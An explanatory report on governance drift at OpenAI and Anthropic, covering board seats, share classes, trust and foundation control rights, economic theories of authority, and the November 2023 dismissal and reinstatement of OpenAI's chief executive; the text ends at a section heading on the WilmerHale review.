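# Board composition and control rights as indicators of governance drift at AI companies

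## Who controls a company, and what governance drift means

Governance drift is a lasting shift of decision power away from the people or bodies charged with protecting an organisation's mission, whether or not its conduct has changed yet. It is particularly relevant to two large AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, because each set itself up so that people without a financial stake could overrule commercial interests. Outsiders can rarely watch conflicts between the two groups, but they can often find out who sits on a board, who appointed its members and who could abolish the arrangement. The question is how much outsiders can learn about drift from those facts.

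OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left afterwards, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* Since October 2025, a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

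Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. The company first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Control rights are legal powers to elect or remove directors, approve or veto decisions, or change the rules that grant those powers. The trust and the OpenAI Foundation are both mission bodies, meaning that they hold control rights to protect a mission.

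### What a board does, and who picks it

Both companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the basic rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation (the company's charter) gives that job to someone else. In practice the board hires and fires the chief executive, approves the largest deals and leaves most of the rest to managers. A majority of the board is enough for a meeting, and decisions normally need a majority of the directors present. On a board of seven, four directors can meet and three of them can approve a decision.

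Shareholders elect directors and can remove them, usually without giving a reason, but directors cannot remove one another. In *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, restated this rule and struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board (cited in Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*).

A company doesn't have to give every share one vote. It can issue several classes of shares, and a class may carry ten votes a share, no votes, or the right to fill particular board seats without any claim on profits. If one class elects a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Newspaper families and technology founders have long used such classes to sell stock while keeping control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) places Anthropic's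 five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale, in that tradition.

Investors can therefore hold every claim on a company's profits without controlling the company. Suppose investors own all the shares that earn profits, and a trust owns a single share that earns nothing but elects four of seven directors. The investors could not remove those four directors even by a unanimous vote. OpenAI is a less extreme case. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, yet only the Foundation appoints the board.

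The power to appoint directors has limits. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders as a whole, not to whoever appointed them, and they may act against the appointer's wishes. Ordinary shareholders also usually keep a vote on mergers and charter amendments.

### Vetoes, observers and controlled companies

Investors who cannot elect a majority of the board often bargain for a veto instead, typically over new share issues or a sale of the company. The terms may be in a private contract. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier version of Anthropic's charter under which certain matters needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred shareholders. A separate, secret agreement listed those matters. This gave that director a conditional veto, which only a majority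 of at least 61% could override.

A board observer attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. Investors sometimes prefer the role because it gives them information without a director's legal duties. OpenAI uses it differently. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is a voting director of the Foundation and, Stokel-Walker reports, a non-voting observer of the commercial board. Counting only votes may understate the influence of such an observer.

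"Controlled company" is a stock exchange category. Listed companies must ordinarily have a majority of independent directors, and independent directors must oversee executive pay and board nominations. A company is exempt from those requirements if one person, one group or another company holds more than half the votes for directors, though it must still have an independent audit committee. According to its own filing, Anthropic is a controlled company. The label shows that voting power is concentrated but doesn't indicate the holder's goals, so it could apply to a company controlled by a founder who prioritizes growth or by a charity that prioritizes caution.

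### Non-profit, public benefit corporation, purpose trust

A charitable non-profit has no owners. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation and its charitable purpose, and in many non-profits they choose their own successors. There are no shareholders to sue directors who breach these duties, so enforcement is mainly up to the state attorney general, acting for the public. This is why the attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and why OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding accepting California's conditions.

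A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Directors owe no enforceable duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a person harmed by a PBC's product cannot sue them for giving the public's interests too little weight. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less.

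Going public makes the threshold much easier to meet. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic estimated shortly before its offering, fewer than 29,000 shares would be enough, and the company and some existing stockholders were offering a total of 825 million shares.

Plaintiffs who get through it face a standard that is lenient towards directors. In July 2026 Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook issued Delaware's first decision on the duties of PBC directors, *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors through convertible debt that would take their holding from about 25% of the company to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal. When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders.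 Cook concluded that this duty does not bind PBC directors, who have other interests to balance. He dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour, which protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so poor that nobody of sound judgment would approve it.

The plaintiffs mainly attacked the committee's search for a better price. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the plaintiffs did not challenge the committee's balancing as a whole. It is still unclear how a complaint about neglect of the mission would fare. The case does establish that investors can go from holding a quarter of a PBC to holding most of it without a court finding any breach of duty, which is awkward for anyone who relies on the PBC form alone.

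A purpose trust exists to achieve a purpose and has no beneficiaries in the usual sense. It appeals to business owners who want a company to outlive them because the people making the decisions do not gain directly when profits rise (Oregon State Bar, 2025). Since there are no beneficiaries to hold the trustees to the purpose, someone else has to. Under the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2019), the trust's terms can name that person, and if they do not, the Court of Chancery appoints one.

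Anthropic's trust takes this form. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside counsel, drafted the trust and described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post for Harvard Law School's governance forum. They write that trustees must use their powers so that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects. They gave the right to enforce that duty to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. These enforcers all belong to the business that the trustees are supposed to check, and none represents the public.

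### Who counts as independent

An independent director is, roughly, someone who has no job at the company and no material ties to it, but tests of independence differ on which ties count as material.

Ruth Hale is an invented director of an invented AI company listed on Nasdaq. She has never worked there and owns none of its shares, but most of her wealth is a $40 million stake, or 4%, in a firm that sells it cooling equipment. The AI company pays that firm $30 million a year, and the firm's total revenue is $1 billion. Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* gives Nasdaq's limit on payments to an organisation tied to a director as 5% of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. The limit here is $50 million, so Hale can still count as independent. (The payment rule probably wouldn't cover a 4% holder with no role in the firm anyway.) On the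 New York Stock Exchange, the limit would be $20 million, and Hale would no longer count as independent if she took a job with the supplier. On either exchange, the board must also judge whether some other relationship compromises her independence.

A stricter test would apply if the board voted on a contract that would triple the orders. Section 144 of the Delaware Code covers dealings with any organisation in which a director has a financial interest, and it sets no revenue threshold. One way to protect such a deal from legal challenge is to have informed, disinterested directors approve it. A court would start by presuming Hale disinterested, because her board had found that she met Nasdaq's criteria. But her fortune is tied up in the seller, and a specific fact like that can defeat the presumption, so she would very probably fail this test.

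A vote to stop training a model for safety reasons would also mean fewer orders for the supplier. Section 144 would not cover that vote because it involves no contract. Critics who would still call Hale conflicted are applying a tougher standard, which is whether she benefits when the company grows.

Under the PBC rules, however, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would do so at an ordinary company. A director with a fortune in company stock can therefore count as disinterested when weighing profit against the mission.

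A category based on directors' incentives is useful for studying drift. A director is investor-aligned if investors elected them, an investor employs them, or they hold a financial interest that rises with the company's value. Many such directors would pass a stock exchange's independence test, so a board can be both mostly independent and mostly investor-aligned.

Directors who sit on both the mission body's board and the board of the company it controls supervise themselves, even if they own no stock. According to the OpenAI Report Card (2026), a scorecard by critics of OpenAI, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the commercial board.

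### Drift in power and change in conduct

The closest idea to governance drift in the legal literature is "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey *Artificial Intelligence*, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will slide towards maximising profit despite their unusual structures. It blames "superstakeholders", meaning stakeholders with significant claims on a start-up's future profits. Governance drift is a change in who makes a company's decisions rather than in what the company pursues, and either kind of drift can occur without the other.

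Governance drift is a change in who controls a company, and it can occur without a change in the company's conduct. For example, a mission body might sign away its right to elect a majority of the board while the company keeps releasing the same products under the same policies. The effects might not appear until the first serious disagreement. If a company weakens a safety policy while its directors and voting rights stay the same, its conduct has changed, perhaps for the worse, but governance drift has not occurred.

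The shift also has to last, so a director's illness or a seat left empty for two months during a search is not drift. Power can move towards a mission body, too. Morley and colleagues describe a plan under which Anthropic's trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three.

Drift is not wrong by definition. Fried and Reiter (2026) are wary of mission bodies in general. Their paper is titled *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, after the ice-cream maker whose independent board fought with its corporate owner. In their account, both companies raise money from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of the profit to give up. A reader who shares that worry could accept every finding of drift and consider the drift an improvement.

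"Decision power" has two senses: formal control is the legal right to decide, and effective control is the ability to make a decision last. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had formal control but turned out to lack effective control. Legal documents record formal control far better than effective control.

### Seats, appointments and rules

Board membership is the easiest indicator to count and the quickest to change. According to loops, one of the four Anthropic board seats that the trust fills was empty in October 2026. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. The vacancy changed the balance of votes on the board, but the trust still had the right to fill the fourth seat.

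The power to appoint directors changes hands less often than the directors themselves change, and there is usually a document recording it when it does. One can measure this power by the share of seats each holder fills and whether that holder can also remove the directors it picks. The significance of several new directors depends on whether a mission body selected them freely or the chief executive supplied the names, and the document may not show which happened.

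The power to change the rules matters most over a long period and is the hardest to see. A mission body that elects every director is weak if investors can abolish it at the next meeting, and one that elects only a minority is stronger than it looks if amendments require its consent. The original design of Anthropic's trust allowed a sufficiently large majority of stockholders to amend the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". loops found nothing in the pre-listing charter that would let other shareholders override the trust, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

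## Why control rights might reveal drift, and why they might not

Control rights matter because no agreement can settle every decision in advance, and these rights determine who makes the decisions it leaves open. But a legal right to decide is of little use to people who lack the information or leverage to exercise it. Power can therefore shift without any change to the legal documents, and the documents can change for reasons unrelated to the mission.

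### What contracts leave out

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguished the specific rights a contract spells out from the residual rights, which cover everything else. Their example is a publisher that pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book. If the publisher later wants a second print run and the contract doesn't provide for one, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens. In their theory, owning something means holding the residual rights over it, and one party can gain those rights only if another loses them.

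*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that opens next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine can charge a high price for low-ash coal because the plant has no cheap alternative. If the plant had bought the mine at the start, it could have required the mine to supply low-ash coal.

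A safety mission is much harder to write into a contract than the quality of coal. In 2015 nobody could have listed the conditions under which OpenAI should release a model that finds security holes in software. A charter can state a purpose and specify who picks the directors, but it must leave most decisions to the directors. A change in control rights therefore affects decisions nobody has foreseen, unlike a change to a safety policy, which affects only what the policy covers.

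Even a long document may leave an important decision unassigned. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. Without such a requirement, the decision would fall to the board by default, and the board could leave it to managers.

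Hart notes, however, that if nobody else can run the mine, its manager can still demand a huge raise for switching to low-ash coal, even as an employee of the power plant. The plant's right to fire the manager is then worth very little. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem after dismissing Altman in November 2023.

### Who decides when the board is poorly informed

Boards can also lose control without any confrontation. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which roughly correspond to formal and effective control. In the paper's model, the difference between the two comes from information.

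The paper models a principal and an agent, and one of its examples is a board and its managers. The managers look for a project for the company. There are at least three candidates, which look identical until someone investigates them, and some are so bad that nobody would choose blindly. The board would get a profit of B from its favourite project, while the managers would get a private benefit of b from theirs, such as prestige or better career prospects.

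The board and the managers both investigate the projects. The board learns everything about them with probability E, and the managers with probability e. Each side otherwise learns nothing. Either side can raise its probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort. The managers then make a recommendation, and the board decides.

An informed board picks its own favourite and doesn't need the recommendation. An uninformed board approves whatever informed managers propose. It has the right to refuse, but it has nothing better to put in the proposal's place, and the managers' favourite is worth something to it on average, namely a fraction α of B. Likewise, the board's favourite gives the managers a fraction β of b. If neither side is informed, nothing happens. The expected payoffs, before subtracting the cost of effort, are:

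Board: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Managers: E × βb + (1 − E) × e × b

If the board is informed with probability 0.2 and the managers with probability 0.9, the board makes its own choice 20% of the time, the managers effectively decide 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and there is no project in the remaining 8% of cases. The board has formal authority over all of these decisions. If α is 0.6, the board's expected payoff is 0.2B + 0.432B. About two thirds of that comes from decisions the managers effectively made, so a board that approves nearly everything may be behaving quite sensibly.

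If the board hands its formal authority to the managers and neither side changes its effort, the managers decide 90% of the time instead of 72%. This 18-percentage-point difference is E × e, the chance that both sides are informed, because only then could the board have overruled the managers. In a simple version of the model, α is also the chance that both sides prefer the same project, so the transfer would change the project chosen in only 7% of cases. If the board were informed 70% of the time, the figure would be about 25%.

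The same legal change can thus be a large loss for one board and a formality for another. How much a mission body gave up depends on how much it knew beforehand, which the legal documents rarely show.

Aghion and Tirole list several things that give subordinates more real authority. A board with too many activities to supervise learns less about each one. Urgency has a similar effect, because the board stops investigating a product and approves it sooner when the product's life is shorter. Performance pay also gives managers more influence, because they work harder to find good projects and the board sees less need to check. All of these are likely at a fast-growing AI company that replaces its best model every few months.

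Strong formal powers can make a board less informed. In the model, managers who might be overruled volunteer information only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.9 and β is 0.6, meaning that managers would get 60% of their benefit from the board's preferred option, they do better by keeping quiet. This risk is especially high for a mission body, because its purpose is to disagree with managers when profit and the mission conflict.

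Rights to information can help reveal drift. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees of Anthropic's trust can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose and are entitled to advance notice of certain key board actions. But the company may withhold some material, for example to protect customers' confidential information, and trustees have to know what to ask for.

### Amoral drift

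Neither theory predicts which way power will move. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017), the source of the term "amoral drift", does predict that without safeguards, public companies will come to give less weight to the harm they do.

In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage. Shareholders who put enough weight on the damage would vote for the clean option, and the company would be worth $100. A bidder who cares only about money then offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the company at $120, and says that if it wins control, it will buy out anyone who refused at a valuation of $110. (The two bid prices are illustrative.) Each small shareholder knows that their own choice will hardly affect the result. If the bid fails, those who sold at $120 can buy back at $100. If it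 succeeds, they get $120 instead of $110. So they all sell, including those who would have voted against the bid, and the bidder makes $30 by polluting. Nobody makes the opposite bid, because buying a dirty company for $150 and cleaning it up would lose $50.

Hart and Zingales concede that such takeovers have largely stopped in the United States. Court decisions have made it very difficult to offer the low second price, and "poison pills", defences against hostile buyers, effectively force a shareholder vote. Hart and Zingales think some drift continues because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

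The takeover mechanism hardly applies to Anthropic, because the co-founders' company holds a majority of the general votes. But ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the stock market listing as a source of new pressure to deliver profits. Investors don't always push for profits, however. *The New Corporate Governance* (Hart and Zingales, 2022) describes shareholders who press companies to act on environmental and social issues even where this may reduce market value.

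Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita applied the idea to AI within weeks of the dismissal at OpenAI. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew five lessons from the episode, two of which bear directly on control rights. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives, and that even creative structures will struggle to contain the profit motive. He thought a "waterproof solution" might exist but that nobody had found one.

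Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. In *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, Tallarita (2024) argued that the case showed how hard it is to make a social purpose enforceable, and that policymakers who relied on AI companies to regulate themselves could be making a fatal mistake. Anyone persuaded by this should think drift fairly likely at an AI company even before looking at its board.

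A company can weaken its investors by giving its founders more votes, but Tallarita points out that this makes the founders harder to restrain if they also run the company.

### Employees and suppliers with a stake

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic defended themselves against ordinary shareholders, who posed little danger while the companies were private, but gave equity to people who posed a greater one. Employees on fixed salaries usually want a stable employer, while those with shares gain from risky growth. These gains can be very large. A sale of employees' shares in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

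Unlike ordinary shareholders, skilled employees can also bring an AI company to a halt by leaving, and a large supplier of computing power can do the same by cutting off access. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and the owner of the servers it ran on, and Altman once said that losing those servers would leave OpenAI's work "effectively paralyzed". The chapter's account of what happened inside OpenAI in 2023 is openly speculative, but its general argument requires only that some people are hard to replace and gain when profits rise.

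Partners of this kind don't need a board seat to have influence. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026, less than 1% of what Anthropic raised. Broadcom already supplied the company with computing equipment and offered financing to help it pay the rent, and most of Broadcom's leverage probably comes from the equipment. Google invested about $10 billion. The trust and the founders still controlled the election of all seven directors, so a count of board seats would have been the same before and after the sale.

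The chapter proposes some remedies that would not change the board. A company could give staff more shares if it avoided accidents, though safety is hard to measure and some dangers might appear long after the shares had been awarded. It could also borrow through bonds that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. This would make drift expensive for existing shareholders, but finding enough buyers for the bonds would be difficult.

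### The case for trusts and foundations

Defenders of mission bodies reply that a commitment can last without being impossible to change. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers behind Anthropic's trust, describe it as a "modest experiment", and a failsafe lets stockholders end it. The majority required grows over time, so investors can end the experiment most easily while the design is untested, and find it harder as the technology becomes more powerful. The lawyers also report that the founders believe safety and commercial success go together. If they are right, the trustees would seldom have to choose between the two.

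Hart and Zingales offer some independent support. Charitable foundations let like-minded directors choose their successors, and they mostly keep to their founders' wishes, with exceptions such as the Ford Foundation. The method works less well in companies, where it also protects incompetent managers. They suggest that the two forms could be combined by having a foundation hold a large block of a company's shares, as the Carlsberg Foundation does.

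*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reviews research on companies controlled by foundations. This research finds that they are fairly profitable and suggests that some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers helps to protect the mission. OpenAI has little of this separation, since its two boards share nearly all their directors. Anthropic's trustees are more separate but serve one-year terms, and the chapter expresses doubt that they will come to feel like owners.

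Whether the investors' exit is a strength also depends on one's priorities. Fortune (2026) reports that Jesse Fried, the critic of mission bodies, prefers Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because of this exit. Someone who wants the mission to survive commercial pressure would see the same clause as the structure's main weakness.

### How much one change should count

Some changes, such as a mission body's permanent loss of its right to elect most of the board, are drift by definition. Most are less clear, such as when a board grows from five seats to seven or a former banker replaces a director known for worrying about safety. Such a change is stronger evidence of drift if it is rare at companies that are not drifting.

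Suppose that 30 out of 100 AI companies are drifting, and that a certain change of control happens at 80% of those companies and at 40% of the rest. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.) The change then happens at 24 drifting companies and 28 others. Seeing it at a company should therefore raise the probability of drift from 30% to only about 46% (24 out of 52), so the company is still probably not drifting. If the change doesn't happen, the probability falls to 12.5%.

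The change is weak evidence because it is only twice as common at drifting companies as at others. Rarer events can be stronger evidence. Suppose that 40% of drifting companies rewrite their appointment rules just after a dispute with the mission body, and only 5% of other companies do. Observing such a rewrite would raise the probability of drift from 30% to 77%. Not observing one would lower it only to 21%, because most drifting companies don't rewrite their rules this way either.

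Changes of control tend to come in groups, so several together may be little more evidence of drift than one. A company that is about to list its shares may add directors, set up committees and create new share classes within a few months, all for the same reason. If two changes are independent and each is twice as common under drift, seeing both raises the probability of drift from 30% to 63%. If the second always comes with the first, the probability rises only to 46%, the same as after one change.

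### Changes that are not drift

Growth alone can change a board. A company with thousands of employees needs more oversight than a start-up, and new investors often bargain for a seat or a veto each time it raises money. Listing on a stock exchange adds requirements, including an independent audit committee, and people who can supervise a large company's accounts often come from finance or big business. A company may also need a director who understands data centres or government. A new director from an investment bank could therefore be a sign of drift or just the best available candidate for the audit committee.

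Sometimes a change in control rights only carries out what the parties agreed years earlier. Hart describes research by Kaplan and Strömberg on contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists, which often make control depend on results. If earnings fall below a set level, the investors may take over the board, and if the company does very well, they give up most of their control rights. Such a change can still harm a company's mission, but the time to look for drift is when the parties signed or amended the contract.

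Other changes protect a company from its investors. Before Anthropic's listing, The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* described a plan to give the founders extra votes, alongside the trust's power over the board. This was a major change in control rights, but it reduced the voting power of future shareholders and didn't affect the trust's seats. Whether it helps the mission depends on the founders, so Tallarita's concern about executives applies here too.

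The hardest cases have more than one cause. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it difficult to list at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. OpenAI might need the money, but that wouldn't rule out drift, because the Foundation could still lose power permanently.

### Drift without a change in control

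Power can also shift while the directors, votes and charter stay the same. In the Aghion-Tirole example, suppose the board was informed with probability 0.4 until growth and faster releases cut this to 0.2. The managers' share of decisions would rise from 54% to 72%, and no document would record the change.

Delegation makes drift difficult to detect. Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's own safety framework, the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, but the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release. If it never does, its members may be poorly informed, may agree with the decisions, or may be saving their authority for something more important. Aghion and Tirole regard the last as a reasonable way to keep subordinates motivated.

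Managers tend not to propose what they expect the board to reject, so a board that rarely overrules them could be strong or weak. Aghion and Tirole suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions, and finding out whom people in the organisation try to win over. Outsiders can partly check who benefits, but they would need inside help for the rest.

Appointments can drift too, even if the power to make them stays where it was. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, but according to Morley and colleagues, they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The rule is sensible for people who have to work together, but over several rounds of appointments it could, without any change to the legal documents, produce trustees who rarely disagree with management.

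Finally, employees and suppliers may influence a board without making any threats. Directors who remember November 2023 may decide that they can no longer realistically dismiss a chief executive, and so never vote on it.

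## Case evidence: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, and by 21 November it had agreed to reinstate him. The episode is probably the clearest test so far of formal control at an AI company. Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which most of the episode's participants testified under oath and a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports.

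### Six directors and a narrow majority

The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* lists the six directors. Altman, Greg Brockman (the president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. The other three were Adam D'Angelo (chief executive of the website Quora), Tasha McCauley (a technology entrepreneur) and Helen Toner (of a research centre at Georgetown University). OpenAI (2023) called these three independent and said they held no equity.

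Investors had no vote because the bylaws allowed only directors to elect or remove directors, as Reuters' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes* reports. A majority could remove any director, including the chair, at any time and without cause, according to an article republished by AIPressRoom. The board therefore had strong legal powers to protect OpenAI's mission.

However, the majority against Altman was new. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* records that two directors, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, resigned in March and July 2023. If both had stayed, the board would have had eight members, and four votes would have been one short of a majority. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The resignations therefore changed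 what the board could do, though its rules stayed the same.

Sutskever's role in the dismissal is a problem for classifying directors by financial interest. Heath (2026) reports in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that Sutskever owned $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares at the time, which would class him as investor-aligned. Yet the three independent directors had only half the votes, so they needed his to dismiss Altman.

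### What the directors knew

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever approached her with concerns about Altman's honesty. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

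The directors also had their own complaints. Toner learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report from the trial that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. McCauley spoke of resistance to oversight, lies, and worries among senior staff. The Mendocino Voice (2026) quotes her as saying the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". This resembles the problem in Aghion and Tirole's model, except that the board suspected its main source of information was misleading it. Altman denied this, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to California Insider.

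The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Sutskever admitted that he had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences it described, and said it hadn't occurred to him to do so. One section concerned an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through it. When he wrote the memo, he thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed the review, but he later realised that his knowledge was only second-hand. He also called the dismissal process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

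### From Friday to Tuesday

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on Friday, at a meeting without Brockman, and minutes later held another meeting to remove Brockman from the board. Their public statement said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

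The directors expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he resigned that day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) cites reports that three more people had left by the evening, including the research director, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of the dismissal, although Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he couldn't get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards and described the affair as "amateur city".

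The American Bazaar reports Nadella's testimony that, within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a fallback subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff. The directors were also looking for alternatives. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He opposed the idea and thought the other directors were more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

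At another meeting, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. This matters for a mission body's bargaining position, because directors who would rather lose the company than give way are much harder to pressure than directors who want to save it.

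Meanwhile, Murati was working to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and told staff that it stood firmly by its decision to dismiss Altman. But Shear also proved an unreliable ally, threatening to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

In a letter on Monday 20 November, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft's new subsidiary unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Fortune (2023) counted more than 700 signatures that day out of roughly 750 employees, and Field gives a later total of more than 750. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever's was also on the letter. Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign". Nadella said publicly the same day that "surprises are bad" and that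 OpenAI's governance had to change (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

The board agreed on Tuesday to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair alongside Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Taylor told staff that the new board would oversee an independent review and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer. The departing directors won some concessions, including that neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at this point.

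The three independent directors also still had the votes to refuse. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had four members, so the three were a majority even when Sutskever changed sides. Only directors could elect directors, so the new board needed their consent. Power changed hands under the same rules the board had used on Friday, so the bylaws would not have shown the change.

### The bargaining power of staff and Microsoft

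Employees who hold shares in a start-up usually risk a lot of money by threatening to resign, because they may lose their unvested shares and find it hard to sell the rest. Microsoft could have removed most of that risk. Nadella testified that hiring Altman's team and many of the employees, and matching their pay and equity, might have cost nearly $25 billion, or about $33 million each if divided among 750 people.

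Staff also had money at stake if they stayed. A sale of employees' shares, completed in February 2024, was still pending that week, and shares in a leaderless company would have been much harder to sell at the same price. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* argues that the protest letter might have meant more if its signatories had not stood to gain from selling shares at a company valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion.

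Some people signed the letter for reasons other than money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. According to SarkariForms, she said Altman's return seemed the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Sutskever, who had more to lose than almost anyone, said he was not worried about his shares. A signature shows that someone wanted Altman back that Monday, not whether they thought he had been honest with the board.

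Microsoft's power had limits too. Nadella didn't want to spend $25 billion to rebuild a company he had already paid for, and he worried that Altman and Brockman might join Google or start a rival. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates to the directors choosing a new board, but none got a seat at first. Nadella also objected to two other people because of their ties to Google and Amazon. He testified that Microsoft could have done nothing if OpenAI had ignored its recommendations.

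Nobody carried out the main threat, which was to leave, so it is impossible to know how many people would have. Altman told staff afterwards that the company hadn't lost a single employee. The directors had to guess the number within a few days, while their own interim chief executive opposed them.

### The WilmerHale review

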